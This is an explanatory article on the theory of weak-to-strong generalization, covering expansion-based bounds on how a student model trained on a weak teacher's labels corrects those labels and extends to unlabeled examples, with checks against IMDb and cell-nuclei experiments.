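# How a strong model can outperform its weak teacher: the theory of Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan

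## The puzzle: why a student does not simply copy its teacher's mistakes

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when a capable machine learning model, trained on labels from a less capable model or a crude rule, becomes more accurate than the source of its labels. Practitioners have relied on it for years because crude labels are far cheaper than careful ones. It drew wider attention in 2023, when OpenAI ran experiments that used weak models in place of humans supervising systems more capable than they are. In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) proved that the effect must occur under certain conditions.

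Their running example is a classifier that sorts film reviews into positive and negative. A simple rule labels the reviews, so no person has to read them. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible", negative if it contains "horrible", and leaves it unlabeled if it contains neither. We assume for simplicity that no review contains both words. A neural network then trains on the labeled reviews.

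Researchers call this way of producing training data programmatic weak supervision. In *Fast and Three-rious*, Fu, Chen and colleagues (2020) give an example of why such rules need to be able to abstain. Suppose an analyst wants to find interviews with Bernie Sanders in a television archive and searches the captions for his name. Finding the name is strong evidence of an interview, but hosts rarely repeat a guest's name after the introduction, so the rule should abstain when the name is absent. A large language model can take the place of the rule, labeling only the examples on which it is confident.

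The rule (or weak model) is the *teacher*, and the model that trains on its output is the *student*. A *pseudolabel* is a label the teacher gives, and it may be wrong. For example, a review that calls a film "an incredible burden" gets a positive pseudolabel. The examples with pseudolabels form the *covered set*, S, and those on which the teacher abstains form the *uncovered set*, T. The two-word rule covers 6% of the IMDb reviews that Lang and colleagues use.

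The *teacher error rate*, α, is the share of covered examples in one true class that the teacher labels wrongly. Positive and negative reviews each have their own α, and the theory assumes that both are strictly between 0 and 1/2. The student has two error rates. Its *weak error* is how often it disagrees with the teacher on covered examples, and its *true error* is how often it disagrees with the correct label. We want a low true error, but we can measure only the weak error during training.

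A student can improve on its teacher in two ways. In *pseudolabel correction*, the student's true error on covered examples is lower than the teacher's. In *coverage expansion*, the student does well on examples that the teacher left unlabeled. Either can happen without the other, so Lang and colleagues bound them separately. Later theoretical work, such as *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens* (2024), has adopted the same division into covered and uncovered sets.

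### Copying minimizes the training error

On a naive view of training, neither effect should happen. Suppose the two-word rule mislabels 20% of the covered reviews in each class, so α = 0.2. A student that copies the rule exactly has a weak error of zero and a true error of 20% on these reviews. A student that labels every covered review correctly disagrees with the rule wherever the rule is wrong, so its weak error is 20%. Minimizing weak error therefore favors the copy over the perfect classifier. The uncovered reviews never enter the training objective, so the student's labels on them don't affect it.

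Some students do copy their teacher's mistakes. For example, a bag-of-words classifier ignores word order and adds up one learned weight for each word in the text. It can put a large positive weight on "incredible", a large negative weight on "horrible" and zero on everything else. It then reproduces the teacher perfectly, including the mistake on "incredible burden". Uncovered reviews all score zero, so they get the same default answer. A penalty on large weights may rule this solution out, so how the student is trained matters as well as the type of model.

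The same pseudolabels can instead be used to train a simple linear classifier on top of SentenceBERT, a pretrained network that turns a text into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar embeddings, and no single number in the embedding stands for the word "incredible". The review about the burden has an embedding similar to those of other complaints, many of which the rule correctly marked negative. A linear classifier that called this review positive would probably have to get some of those complaints wrong too. This student can therefore improve on the rule for the covered reviews and give sensible answers on the uncovered ones.

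Students often don't copy their teachers exactly, even when they have the capacity to. Lang and colleagues cite a 2021 study of knowledge distillation (training one network to imitate another) by Stanton and colleagues, in which the students could in principle have matched their teachers exactly but did not. Stanton's group attributed this partly to optimization difficulties. So the obstacle may be the type of student or the way training searches for a solution. Either way, a useful theory has to take the student into account, which earlier theory mostly did not do.

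### Why random noise is the wrong model

The literature on learning from noisy labels suggests one possible explanation. Its standard models treat labeling errors as random. Under class-conditional noise, for example, all reviews in the same class, such as all negative reviews, have the same chance of being mislabeled. If that chance is below one half for both classes, the correct label is still the more likely one for every review, and the errors average out with enough data.

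The teacher's errors do not average out, because the two-word rule is a fixed function of the text. It labels the "incredible burden" review positive every time, along with every other complaint that contains "incredible". For any given review, the probability of a wrong label is therefore either 0 or 1. More data labeled this way makes it easier for the student to learn the rule, including its mistakes. Noise models that let the error probability depend on the example could be stretched to cover this case, but Lang and colleagues doubt that this is a sensible use of them.

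The uncovered set causes a separate problem. Statisticians often correct for unrepresentative training data by giving underrepresented examples more weight, but this requires at least some examples of every kind. Here every review in the training data contains one of the two words, so reweighting cannot make up for the lack of reviews with neither.

### A bound that permits 98% error

Theorists of programmatic weak supervision have mostly studied a different question, how to merge many conflicting rules. Fu and colleagues' elegant method codes each rule's vote as +1 or −1 and assumes that the errors of three rules are independent given the true label. The average product of two rules' votes then equals the product of their accuracies (on a scale from −1 to 1). The three pairs of rules give three equations in three unknown accuracies, which one can solve without any correct labels. The resulting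 "label model" merges the votes into probabilistic labels for training the student.

Fu and colleagues also bound the student's error. Up to terms that shrink as the data grow, their bound rests on how far the label model's probabilities are from the truth. Lang and colleagues work out what it gives for the two-word rule, assuming balanced classes, the same α and the same coverage in both, and a label model that has learned the rule's accuracy perfectly:

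- For a covered review that the rule labels correctly, the label model gives the right answer probability 1 − α, where the truth is 1, and the wrong answer α, where the truth is 0. The total gap is 2α.
- For a covered review that the rule gets wrong, the same sum comes to 2(1 − α).
- For an uncovered review, the label model can only say fifty-fifty, and the gap is 1.

A fraction 1 − α of the covered reviews has the right pseudolabel and a fraction α the wrong one. Averaging the gaps gives

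P(S) · 4α(1 − α) + P(T),

where P(S) and P(T) are the shares of covered and uncovered examples. With 6% coverage and α = 0.2 this is 0.06 × 0.64 + 0.94, or about 0.98. The guarantee permits the student to be wrong on 98% of all reviews, when a coin flip would be wrong on 50%. And this is the generous version, since the calculation drops the student's own disagreement with the label model, which could only push the number up.

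Most of the 0.98 comes from the uncovered reviews, all of which the bound counts as errors. On the covered reviews, the bound still allows the student a 64% error rate when its teacher's is 20%. Since 4α(1 − α) exceeds α whenever α is below 3/4, the bound cannot guarantee pseudolabel correction for any teacher the theory admits. The formula does not depend on the student, so it gives the same number for a bag-of-words classifier and a classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings.

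Fu and colleagues proved the theorem for another purpose. They wanted to show that estimating the rules' accuracies adds little error, and that this error shrinks at the same rate as in ordinary supervised learning. But their own experiments show the effect that the bound misses. In four of seven tasks, the student beat the label model that had taught it. On sentiment in posts about the weather, the label model's F1 score (which balances false alarms against misses) was 77.6 and the student's was 88.9. For spotting television commercials, where the rules relied on simple cues such as black frames, Fu and colleagues credit the student with picking up subtler features of the picture. In finding Sanders interviews, the label model stayed slightly ahead, 93.0 to 91.9. One of its sources was a face classifier already trained on thousands of pictures of him, so the teacher had information that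 the student could not easily extract from the data it was given.

### A bound that needs two thirds of the data labeled

A more closely related result comes from self-training, in which a model labels fresh data and a new model learns from those labels. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* that the new model can correct errors in the labels it learns from. They assume that the teacher mislabels less than a third of every class and that the data satisfy an expansion condition, which means roughly that any small group of examples has many close variants outside the group. The student minimizes a weighted sum of its disagreement with the teacher and a penalty for giving close variants different labels. In one of their toy distributions, the expansion factor is 6, and the student's error is guaranteed to be at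 most two fifths of the teacher's, plus a term for examples near the border between classes. A teacher with 10% error would yield a student with about 4%.

This result proves pseudolabel correction, but Wei and colleagues assumed a teacher that labels every example. The direct way to allow abstentions is to count each one as a mistake. The uncovered and mislabeled examples together must then make up less than a third of each class, so coverage must exceed two thirds even if the teacher never errs. If the teacher mislabels a fraction α = 0.2 of the examples it covers, coverage must exceed five sixths. The two-word rule covers only 6% of examples, far below both thresholds.

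The penalty is also severe, because it counts an example as a failure if even one permitted variation changes the student's answer. A review with a thousand paraphrases fails if the answer changes on just one of them. A model that passes such a test is called adversarially robust. Ordinary students are not adversarially robust, and Lang and colleagues cite experiments in which both effects appear without any training for it. A practical problem is that the weights in the training objective depend on the expansion factor, which one would have to know in advance.

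### Co-training, where the idea began

Lang and colleagues' explanation builds on a much older method. Blum and Mitchell (1998), in *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, wanted to classify university web pages from very few labeled examples. They noticed that each page has two kinds of evidence, or "views": the words on the page and the words in the links that point to it. A link that reads "my advisor" probably leads to a faculty member's page. So one can label the pages behind such links as probable faculty pages and train a classifier on their text alone. In present terms, the link rule is the teacher and the text classifier is the student.

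Blum and Mitchell assumed that the two views are independent once the true class is fixed. Among faculty pages, for example, the wording of the links doesn't help predict the wording of the page. The faculty pages that the link rule gets wrong therefore look to the student exactly like those it gets right. To the student, the mistakes are random noise that it cannot copy, even though they are a fixed function of the links.

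The arithmetic is short. With two classes, let e be the student's true error on covered examples of one class. Student and teacher disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, and by independence that happens with probability e(1 − α) + (1 − e)α. Setting this equal to the weak error and solving for e gives

true error = (weak error − α) / (1 − 2α).

With α = 0.2, a weak error of 26% means a true error of 10%, half the teacher's. The weak error cannot fall below α, and it equals α only when the student makes no mistakes. Coverage expansion also follows, because whether the teacher abstains, too, depends only on the links, so the student's error within a class is the same on uncovered pages as on covered ones.

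The independence assumption is unrealistically strong, as Blum and Mitchell partly acknowledged. They called it somewhat plausible, because different people write a page and the links to it. But they also proved that, under independence, unlabeled data alone can boost a barely useful predictor to arbitrarily high accuracy, provided the target is learnable from randomly corrupted labels. They remarked that this result could be read as a reason to doubt the assumption. Dasgupta, Littman and McAllester, in *PAC Generalization Bounds for Co-training*, brought the theory closer to practice with a bound that justifies using rules that label only part of the data.

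In *Co-Training and Expansion* (2004), Balcan, Blum and Yang replaced independence with a much weaker condition. If the faculty pages fall into clusters by their text and into other clusters by their links, independence requires every text cluster to mix evenly with every link cluster. They showed that it can be enough for each cluster to connect to just three on the other side, as long as the network is expanding, meaning that no large part of it is nearly cut off from the rest. Labels then spread from cluster to cluster over many rounds, whereas under independence one round would be enough.

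This required them to make the strict assumption that the classifiers are never "confident but wrong". When they relaxed it, in an analysis they called heuristic, coverage at first grew exponentially while the share of confident labels that were correct fell slowly. Once coverage neared its maximum, that share fell quickly. The proof does not apply to a teacher like the two-word rule, which is confidently wrong about every example with the phrase "incredible burden".

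Wei and colleagues observed that an example and a close variant of it can serve as the two views, so the data need not come in two halves. Lang and colleagues use the same idea, and they recover Blum and Mitchell's formula exactly by treating pages with the same text as neighbors. Their own theorems allow a teacher that is often wrong and leaves most examples unlabeled.

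## What the theorems assume and what they prove

One negative review calls a film "a horrible burden" and another calls it "an incredible burden". The two-word rule labels only the first correctly. If a student labels the first review negative and gives close variants of a text the same label, it will also label the second negative, correctly disagreeing with its teacher. Lang and colleagues turn this observation into error bounds. To do so, they have to specify which examples count as close variants, how consistently the student labels them, and how many of the examples the teacher mislabels are close variants of ones it labels correctly.

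### Neighborhoods, robustness and expansion

The *neighborhood* of an example x, written N(x), is the set of its close variants. For text, it could be all fluent paraphrases of x, or all texts whose embeddings lie within some distance of x's embedding. The theorems hold for any symmetric choice of neighborhood, meaning that if x is a neighbor of x′, then x′ is a neighbor of x. The neighborhood of a set U, written N(U), contains every example that is a neighbor of at least one member of U.

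*Robustness* measures how consistently the student labels neighboring points. For a student f, let r(f, x) be the probability that f labels a random neighbor of x differently from x. The student is η-robust at x if r(f, x) ≤ η. Adversarial robustness is the case η = 0, where f must give every neighbor of x the same label as x.

These definitions allow neighbors to have different true labels. But if a paraphrase flips the sentiment of a review, a student that labels both texts correctly is not fully robust at that review. A careless choice of neighborhood therefore makes the robustness requirement harder to meet.

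*Expansion* is a property of the data. Let A and B be two sets of examples. The data satisfy (c, q)-expansion on (A, B) if every subset U of B with P(U | B) > q also satisfies

P(N(U) | A) ≥ c · P(U | B).

For example, let B be 800 reviews that the rule labels correctly and A be 200 that it mislabels. With c = 0.5, any 400 of the reviews in B (half of them) must have neighbors among at least 50 of the reviews in A (a quarter). The parameter q exempts small subsets, and the proofs take c to be at most 1. (Lang and colleagues write the inequality as strict, but their own special case with c = 1 needs it to allow equality.)

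The theorems require expansion only of sets that some student in the class could produce. Depending on the theorem, these are the examples in B that the student is robust on and gets wrong, or those it is robust on and gets right. Requiring expansion of every subset would be far too strong. If half of the correctly labeled reviews had no mislabeled neighbor, they would form a subset with no neighbors in A, so c would be zero for any q below one half. But a linear classifier on SentenceBERT embeddings probably can't single out exactly those reviews.

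The type of student thus affects the bounds through c. A richer class of students produces more sets, and one of them may expand badly, which lowers c. A richer class may also fit the teacher's labels better, which lowers the weak error. Lang and colleagues point out that these effects oppose each other, which fits the experimental finding that the best class size varies from problem to problem.

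### The other assumptions

Besides expansion, the theorems rest on these assumptions:

- Every input has one correct label, and the teacher's output is a fixed function of the input. A review that reasonable readers would classify differently does not fit the model.
- The teacher error rate α lies strictly between 0 and 1/2 in every class. A rule that mislabels 10% of the negative reviews and 60% of the positive ones fails this test, although it is right more often than not when the classes are balanced. One can also split a class into finer groups, such as negative reviews of comedies, and each group then has its own α and c.
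- The student already fits the teacher's labels tolerably well and is robust on most examples. For pseudolabel correction, the covered examples on which it disagrees with the teacher or is not robust may make up at most 1 − q − α of the total. With α = 0.2 and q = 0 that is 80%, so this condition is loose.
- All probabilities refer to the whole population of examples. In practice one knows the weak error only on a finite sample. Standard generalization bounds can cover that gap, and since they involve only the weak error, they are nearly independent of the rest of the argument. Wei and colleagues include such a step, while Lang and colleagues leave it out.
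- The set of possible inputs is finite. This only simplifies the proofs, and its size does not appear in the bounds.

The theorems do not require a minimum coverage or assume that the data follow a particular distribution, such as a mixture of Gaussians. They also do not model training, so they apply to any student that meets the conditions but do not show that training will find one.

### Pseudolabel correction

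Consider the covered examples of a single class, and suppose for now that the student is fully robust. The core of the proof has three steps:

1. The correctly labeled examples that the student gets right have neighbors among the mislabeled ones. Expansion guarantees that if they make up a share a of the correctly labeled examples, they reach at least a share c · a of the mislabeled ones.
2. A robust student gives those neighbors the same label. They belong to the same class, so the label is correct.
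3. The teacher's label for those neighbors is wrong, so the student disagrees with the teacher on all of them.

The student's accuracy on the mislabeled examples is therefore at least c times its accuracy on the correctly labeled ones. Expansion applies only if a is larger than q, and the 1 − q − α condition ensures that it is large enough. (The published proof of this step multiplies by 1 − α where it should divide, but the argument survives the correction.)

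A fully robust student therefore cannot copy its teacher perfectly if c is above 0. A perfect copy is right on every correctly labeled example and wrong on every mislabeled one, but if it were fully robust, expansion would require it to be right on at least a share c of the mislabeled ones. With q = 0, the weak error of a fully robust student is at least cα.

Lang and colleagues state a broader version, in which expansion fails whenever a student in the class can copy the teacher exactly. This would rule out the unregularized bag-of-words classifiers. But their proof works only if the copying student is robust on more than a share q of the correctly labeled examples. Expansion could still hold if the copy were fragile almost everywhere, though the copy would then fail the theorem's condition on the student.

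The bound itself takes a little more arithmetic. By the triangle inequality, the true error is at most the weak error plus α. This trivial bound is too pessimistic about every mislabeled example that the student corrects. It counts such an example once as a disagreement and once as a teacher mistake, when the student has made no error on it. If the student is right on a share b of the mislabeled examples, then

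true error ≤ weak error + α − 2αb.

With two classes this is an equality. Expansion supplies the lower limit on b. The three steps compare b with the student's accuracy on correctly labeled examples, and we want to compare it with the accuracy on all covered examples, which is 1 minus the true error. Converting one into the other replaces c with

c′ = c / (1 − α + cα),

and gives b ≥ c′(1 − true error). Substituting this and solving for the true error yields Theorem B.1 for a fully robust student:

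true error ≤ [weak error − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α).

Suppose a class has 1,000 covered reviews, the teacher mislabels 200 of them (α = 0.2), and a fully robust student disagrees with the teacher on 230 (weak error 0.23). Let q = 0.

With c = 1, c′ is also 1 and the bound is 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05. In the worst case, the student misclassifies 40 of the 800 correctly labeled reviews and 10 of the 200 mislabeled ones. It then disagrees with the teacher on 230 reviews, making 40 new mistakes and correcting 190 of the teacher's.

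With c = 0.5, c′ is about 0.56 and the bound rises to about 0.27, which is higher than the teacher's error. Here the student may get 149 of the correctly labeled reviews wrong and only 81 of the mislabeled ones right. It again disagrees with 230 of the teacher's labels, but now makes 268 errors. The weak error is the same in both cases, so we can't tell from it alone whether the student has improved on its teacher.

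At this weak error, the bound guarantees correction only if c is above about 0.67. A smaller c can suffice if the student fits the teacher more closely. With c = 0.5, the lowest weak error a fully robust student can have is 0.10, and its true error would then be at most 0.10, half the teacher's.

The main text of the paper has a simpler version, Theorem 4.1. For a fully robust student it reads

true error ≤ weak error + α(1 − 3c/2).

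Theorem 4.1 requires that q < ¾(1 − 2α) and that the student disagree with the teacher or fail to be robust on at most (1 − α + 3cα)/4 of the covered examples. These conditions guarantee that the student is right on at least three quarters of the correctly labeled examples, and therefore on at least 3c/4 of the mislabeled ones. In the example, the theorem gives a bound of 0.13 for c = 1 and 0.28 for c = 0.5. This bound is looser than Theorem B.1's, but it makes it easier to see that the bound falls as expansion increases.

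Wei and colleagues' condition runs in the opposite direction, from the student's mistakes on mislabeled examples to correctly labeled examples. It requires c > α/(1 − α), while Theorem B.1 requires only c > 0.

### Coverage expansion

The same reasoning applies to reviews that the teacher leaves unlabeled. Suppose the student wrongly calls "watching it was a burden" positive. If it is robust, it also calls "watching it was a horrible burden" positive. The teacher labeled that review negative, so the mistake on the unlabeled review produces weak error on a labeled one.

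Suppose a fully robust student gets a share m of the uncovered examples of one class wrong. If these mistakes expand into the correctly labeled examples, they reach at least a share c · m of them. Correctly labeled examples make up 1 − α of the covered set, so the weak error is at least c(1 − α)m. Turning this around gives Theorem B.3:

true error on uncovered examples ≤ max(q, weak error / [c(1 − α)]).

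The bound includes a maximum because expansion does not apply to mistakes that make up a share of q or less. In the example with c = 1, the bound is 0.23 / 0.8, or about 0.29.

This is too pessimistic, because it blames all of the weak error on the student's mistakes. A student that labels uncovered reviews correctly must also disagree with the teacher, since some of those reviews have mislabeled neighbors. Theorem 4.2 takes this into account by adding a second expansion condition: the uncovered examples that the student gets right must expand into the mislabeled ones. The weak error is then at least c(1 − α)m + cα(1 − m), where the second term counts the disagreements that come from correct answers. Solving for m gives

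true error on uncovered examples ≤ max(q, [weak error − cα] / [c(1 − 2α)]).

With c = 1, Theorem 4.2 gives 0.03 / 0.6 = 0.05, far below the 0.29 from Theorem B.3. The improvement comes from attributing 19 of the 23 points of weak error to the student's correct answers. With c = 0.5, Theorem B.3 gives 0.58 and Theorem 4.2 gives 0.43, only slightly better than guessing.

Theorem 4.2 also requires that the weak error and the share of uncovered examples on which the student is not robust add up to less than c(1 − q − α). This condition rules out a student that is wrong on nearly all uncovered examples and so has too few correct answers to expand. A more general version, Theorem B.2, allows different values of c for the two expansion conditions.

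Coverage does not appear in either formula, but it can affect c and α. When the teacher labels more examples, each uncovered example has more possible neighbors among them, which tends to raise c. However, the additional labels may be less accurate, which would raise α. Lang and colleagues therefore do not predict that more coverage always helps.

When c = 1, q = 0 and the student is fully robust, the bounds for covered and uncovered examples both reduce to Blum and Mitchell's formula, because these are the conditions of co-training with independent views.

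### From robustness everywhere to robustness on average

Real students are not fully robust, so the bounds need a term for the share ρ of examples on which robustness fails. Theorem B.1 adds 2c′αρ to the numerator. With c = 1 in the running example, if robustness fails on 10% of covered reviews, the bound rises from 0.05 to about 0.12, so the student still beats its teacher, but by much less. On uncovered examples, Theorem 4.2 adds ρ[1 + α/(1 − 2α)], which raises the bound from 0.05 to about 0.18 at the same failure rate.

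With η = 0, however, ρ could easily be close to 100%. If every review has a thousand paraphrases, a student that changes its answer on only one in a hundred of them may not be fully robust on any review.

Allowing a small positive η solves this problem, but the proof then no longer works. Suppose the teacher mislabels only 3 of a review's 1,000 paraphrases. A student could copy the teacher's mistakes on exactly those 3 and still be η-robust with η = 0.01, because its answer changes on only 0.3% of the paraphrases. Ordinary expansion gives the review's connections to those 3 paraphrases full weight, even though they are so few.

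Lang and colleagues therefore use *robust expansion*. They link every pair of neighbors and weight each link by the product of the two examples' probabilities. They then ask how much of A the set U still reaches if an adversary removes a fraction η of the total weight of U's links. Formally, the robust neighborhood size is

P₁₋η(U, A) is the smallest value of P(V | A) over all sets V that keep at least 1 − η of the link weight of U.

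The data satisfy (c, q, η)-robust expansion if this quantity, which replaces P(N(U) | A), is at least c · P(U | B). If the student is η-robust on all of U, the links across which it changes its answer carry at most a fraction η of the weight. The remaining links still reach enough of A for the earlier proofs to work unchanged. The result is Theorem 4.3, which, unlike the earlier expansion results, allows every input to have a neighbor on which the student changes its answer.

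Markov's inequality connects the theorem to a measurable quantity, the average probability γ that the student gives an example and a random neighbor different labels. The student fails to be η-robust on at most a share γ/η of examples. For instance, a student that changes its answer on 1% of neighbors on average fails to be 0.1-robust on at most 10% of examples.

A larger η makes γ/η smaller, but it also lets the adversary remove more links, so c falls or stays the same. If no more than a fraction η of the links lead to mislabeled examples, c is zero. This is a real risk for the two-word rule because, with 6% coverage and α = 0.2, mislabeled reviews are only 1.2% of all reviews, and few paraphrases may land among them. One remedy is to count only covered reviews as neighbors when bounding the error on covered reviews.

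Even then, the bound can weaken substantially. In the independent-views case, if only covered pages of the same class count as neighbors and every page text is equally common, an adversary who removes a fraction η of the links can cut off a fraction η/α of the mislabeled pages, so c falls from 1 to 1 − η/α. With α still at 0.2 and the weak error at 0.23, if the student changes its answer on one neighbor in a thousand, choosing η = 0.02 gives a bound of about 0.13. At five in a thousand, the best η is near 0.04 and the bound is about 0.21, which no longer guarantees that the student beats its teacher.

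## What has been measured on real data

Computing a bound for a real student requires the teacher error rate α, the student's weak error, the expansion c and the share of examples on which the student is not robust. With some correctly labeled examples, α and the weak error can be counted directly. Expansion is harder to measure because a random sample of film reviews almost never contains two that are paraphrases of each other. Searching the sample for neighbors would therefore find none and give an estimate of zero for c.

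### Estimating expansion

Lang and colleagues generate the neighbors instead. The two-word rule mislabels a negative review that includes the sentence "Watching it was an incredible burden". A paraphrase model that cannot output either of the rule's words produces a version with just "a burden", which the rule leaves unlabeled. GPT-4 then rewrites a randomly chosen sentence of that version to include "horrible", and the rule labels the result correctly. Each mislabeled review gets a correctly labeled neighbor in this way, and the estimate for pseudolabel correction is a ratio of two accuracies:

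c ≈ (student's accuracy on the generated neighbors of mislabeled reviews) / (student's accuracy on correctly labeled reviews).

For any given student, this estimate of expansion tends to be too low, because a mislabeled review counts toward expansion if the student gets any of its paraphrases right, and the procedure tries only one.

The c in the theorems is the smallest such ratio over all students in the chosen class. Theorem 5.1 shows that a finite sample is enough to estimate it in principle. With high probability, every student's measured ratio exceeds its true ratio by at most an amount that shrinks like √(d/n), where n is the number of mislabeled reviews in the sample and d is the VC dimension of the class (the size of the largest set of examples that its members can label in every possible way).

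The constants make the theorem's error bound useless at realistic sample sizes. The SentenceBERT model in the experiment turns each text into 768 numbers, so d is 769 for a linear classifier. The 25,000 reviews include only about 110 mislabeled negative reviews. With these values, the theorem allows an error of roughly 100 in a quantity that is at most 1. Reducing the allowed error below 0.1 would take hundreds of millions of mislabeled reviews.

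Finding the worst student is also intractable, even on a fixed sample, so Lang and colleagues use a heuristic. They train the student five times, each time on a random 80% of the covered training reviews, and keep the smallest ratio. Five runs can easily miss the worst case and so overstate c for the whole class. This matters less for the five students themselves, because the proof for a given student uses only the expansion of that student's own set.

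### The IMDb experiment

The IMDb dataset has 25,000 training and 25,000 test reviews, half of them positive. The rule covers 6% of the reviews. Lang and colleagues trained linear classifiers on SentenceBERT embeddings and did not tune the settings. To decide when to stop training, they checked how often the classifier agreed with the rule on a held-out 20% of the covered reviews. Many weak supervision experiments use true labels for this step, which improves the results considerably.

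The student reached 81.8% accuracy on the test reviews, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of classifier trained on true labels. A bag-of-words classifier trained on the rule's labels got 50.1%. It matched the rule's accuracy on covered reviews and labeled every uncovered review negative. The same bag-of-words classifier reached 84.9% when trained on true labels, so it is capable of the task but learned only the rule when trained on the rule's labels.

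For the SentenceBERT student, the error rates and computed bounds were:

| Reviews | Share of all reviews | Teacher's error | Student's mean error | Student's worst error in five runs | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covered, negative | 4% | 0.11 | 0.045 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Covered, positive | 2% | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Uncovered, negative | 46% | no labels | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| Uncovered, positive | 48% | no labels | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.33 |

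The first bound comes from Theorem B.1. For covered negative reviews, the measured expansion was 0.848 and the largest weak error was 0.12, so

c′ = 0.848 / (0.89 + 0.848 × 0.11) ≈ 0.862

bound = [0.12 − 0.11 × (2 × 0.862 − 1)] / (1 − 2 × 0.862 × 0.11) ≈ 0.05.

This bound is less than half the teacher's error of 0.11, and the student did improve on its teacher by about that much. The simpler Theorem 4.1 would have given a bound of 0.09, only just below the teacher's error.

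For covered positive reviews, c was only 0.50 and the bound was above the teacher's error. An upper bound that high is compatible with correction occurring or not, so Lang and colleagues' conclusion that the theory can distinguish the two cases is too strong. On average, the students were slightly more accurate than the rule on these reviews (69.1% against 67.1%), but accuracy varied a lot between runs and the worst student was less accurate than the rule.

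The same figures allow a more direct check of the theory. With two classes, the weak error is the share of labels the student corrects plus the share it changes from right to wrong, and the true error changes by the difference between these shares. If the worst-case figures come from the same run, the student corrected about 86% of the rule's mistakes on negative reviews and got about 3% of its correct labels wrong, while on positive reviews it corrected about 41% and got about 23% wrong. So on positive reviews the student corrected many labels but made at least as many new mistakes.

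By these figures, the student's accuracy on mislabeled reviews was 0.89 times its accuracy on correctly labeled ones for the negative class, and 0.53 times for the positive class. Both ratios are just above the measured values of c (0.85 and 0.50), as the proof requires.

Lang and colleagues also measured expansion in the opposite direction, which an adapted version of Wei and colleagues' theorem requires. It was 0.17 for negative reviews, above the required 0.12, and 0.32 for positive reviews, below the required 0.49. The adapted theorem therefore does not apply to positive reviews with this choice of neighbors.

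On uncovered reviews, both error bounds from Theorem B.2 are below the 0.5 expected from guessing. The simpler Theorem B.3 would have given 0.84 for negative reviews and 0.58 for positive ones, so the improvement over guessing comes entirely from the second expansion condition.

The bound for uncovered negatives is also fragile. Raising the weak error by half a percentage point raises the bound by about 14 points, because the student's mistakes on these reviews expand very little into correctly labeled reviews (c = 0.16). The expansion may be small because reviews that contain "horrible" are blunter than average and remain easy to classify when paraphrased.

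### What the computed bounds leave out

All four bounds omit the term for reviews on which the student is not robust, and Lang and colleagues did not measure how many such reviews there are. On covered negatives, the bound would exceed the teacher's error if robustness failed on more than about 26% of reviews. The measured c belongs to the strict version of the theory (η = 0), so 26% is not a high threshold. Using the more forgiving version would require measuring robust expansion, which could be lower than the measured c.

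The omission matters even more for uncovered negatives. Theorem B.2 requires the weak error and the non-robust share to add up to less than about 0.14, and the weak error alone is 0.12. Each percentage point of non-robust reviews would also add about four points to the bound. (The published formula for this term turns negative at these values, so this figure comes from the preceding line of the proof.)

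The procedure also relies on a classifier trained on true labels to discard generated neighbors that seem to belong to the wrong class. This classifier is wrong on 10.6% of reviews, so some of the neighbors it keeps probably belong to the wrong class. Because it is the same type of model as the student, it will also tend to discard paraphrases that the student would get wrong, which may be another reason for the 0.16.

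The published tables don't quite agree with each other. The worst error on covered negatives (0.04) is lower than the mean error (0.045), which is impossible if both describe the same runs on the same reviews. Given the reported spread of 1.4 percentage points, the worst of the five runs should have had an error of at least 5%. That would leave no gap between the worst error and the bound, though the error would still be far below the teacher's.

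This is one dataset with an unusually simple teacher. The rule's mistakes depend on a single word, so a paraphrase can easily turn a mislabeled review into a correctly labeled one. A teacher that misreads sarcasm would probably also misread most paraphrases of a sarcastic review, and c could be much lower. The check also needs true labels, which could be used to measure the student's error directly. Its use is therefore to test the theory, which is how Lang and colleagues present it.

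### Outlining cell nuclei

Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Enables Fully Automated De Novo Training*, computed the same quantities for a different task, outlining overlapping cell nuclei in images of rat brains. Their teacher was SAM, a general-purpose model for outlining objects, combined with rules that remove duplicate and merged outlines. The student, a network designed for overlapping nuclei, used eight image channels to the teacher's two. Its training data included artificial overlaps made by pasting one nucleus onto another.

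On 100 hand-annotated image tiles from the half of the brain not used for training, the student scored 76.7% on a combined measure of detection and outline quality. The teacher scored 74.7%, and a standard network trained on the teacher's outlines, without the artificial overlaps or extra channels, scored 76.0%. Most of the gain on this measure therefore came from ordinary training on the teacher's labels. The improvement on new images is not coverage expansion in Lang and colleagues' sense, because the teacher can outline nuclei in those images too, although Bai and colleagues use that term for it.

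To apply the theory, they treated each nucleus as a classification problem, counting an outline as correct if it overlapped enough with a hand-drawn one. On 100 tiles from the training half, they found α = 0.19, c = 0.43 and a weak error of 0.17. Unlike Lang and colleagues, they included non-robustness in the calculation, at 15% of nuclei. The resulting bound on the student's error was 0.32, and the true error was 0.16 or 0.17 (their table and text give different values).

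Bai and colleagues consider their bound, which comes from Theorem 4.1, reasonably close to the observed error. But it is well above α, so it does not guarantee any correction, and it is only slightly better than the trivial bound of 0.36, which is the weak error plus α. The tighter Theorem B.1 gives about 0.25, and even a fully robust student would have a bound of 0.22. The student did improve slightly on its teacher, but the theory did not predict this.

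### Which examples carry the teacher's knowledge across

These experiments measure expansion but don't identify the examples that produce it. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, Changho Shin, John Cooper and Frederic Sala propose that they are examples containing both an easy pattern, which teacher and student can both use, and a hard pattern, which only the student can use. A review might contain the word "horrible" and also a subtle complaint about the plot. The teacher labels it correctly because of the word, and the student can learn from that label what such complaints look like. The student can then classify reviews that contain only the complaint. Shin and his coauthors call the share of examples with both patterns the *overlap density*.

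Their main theorem adapts Lang and colleagues' proof. It assumes that correctly labeled examples with both patterns expand into mislabeled examples with only the hard pattern. If ε is the teacher's error rate on hard-only examples, then

true error on hard-only examples ≤ weak error on hard-only examples + ε − 2cε(1 − d − ρ),

where d is how often the student disagrees with the teacher on the correctly labeled overlap examples, and ρ is the share of those on which it is not robust. For example, if ε and the weak error are both 0.4, c is 0.8, and d and ρ are zero, the bound is 0.16. The overlap density itself does not appear in the formula. A higher density presumably helps by giving the student more examples from which to learn the hard pattern, but the theorem does not model that learning, and Shin and colleagues never measure c.

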